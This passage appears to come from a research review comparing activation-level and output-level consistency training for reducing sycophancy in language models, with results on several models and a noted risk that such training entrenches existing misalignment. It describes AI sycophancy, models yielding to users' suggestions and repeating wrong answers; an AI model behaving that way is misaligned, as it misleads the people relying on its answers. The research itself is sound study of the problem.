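The activation-level version did better on three models and the output-level version on two, with differences of at most 2.5 points. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, matching embeddings brought no clear improvement and lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.5 points. Irpan and colleagues conclude that the two versions reduce sycophancy equally well.

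Measurements during the training of Gemma 3 4B show that the two versions work differently. Output-level training reduced sycophancy even though the distance between the embeddings rose. Making the embeddings more alike can therefore make answers more stable, but a network can also learn to give the same answer from embeddings that have moved further apart.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, matched two other kinds of internal quantity, including the attention weights that determine which parts of the text influence one another. Averaged over five models, both methods clearly beat output-level training on one measure of sycophancy. But in a test where a user repeatedly rejected a model's replies, output-level training almost eliminated replies that resembled distress, while all three methods with internal targets made them more frequent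 than before training.

None of these experiments searched for the most persuasive suggestion for each question, so their figures apply to the suggestions tested, not to the worst one. Consistency training also trains a model to match its own earlier behaviour. If the model answers the original question wrongly, a perfectly trained copy repeats the mistake however the user phrases the suggestion. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that the method can reinforce a model's existing unwanted behaviour.
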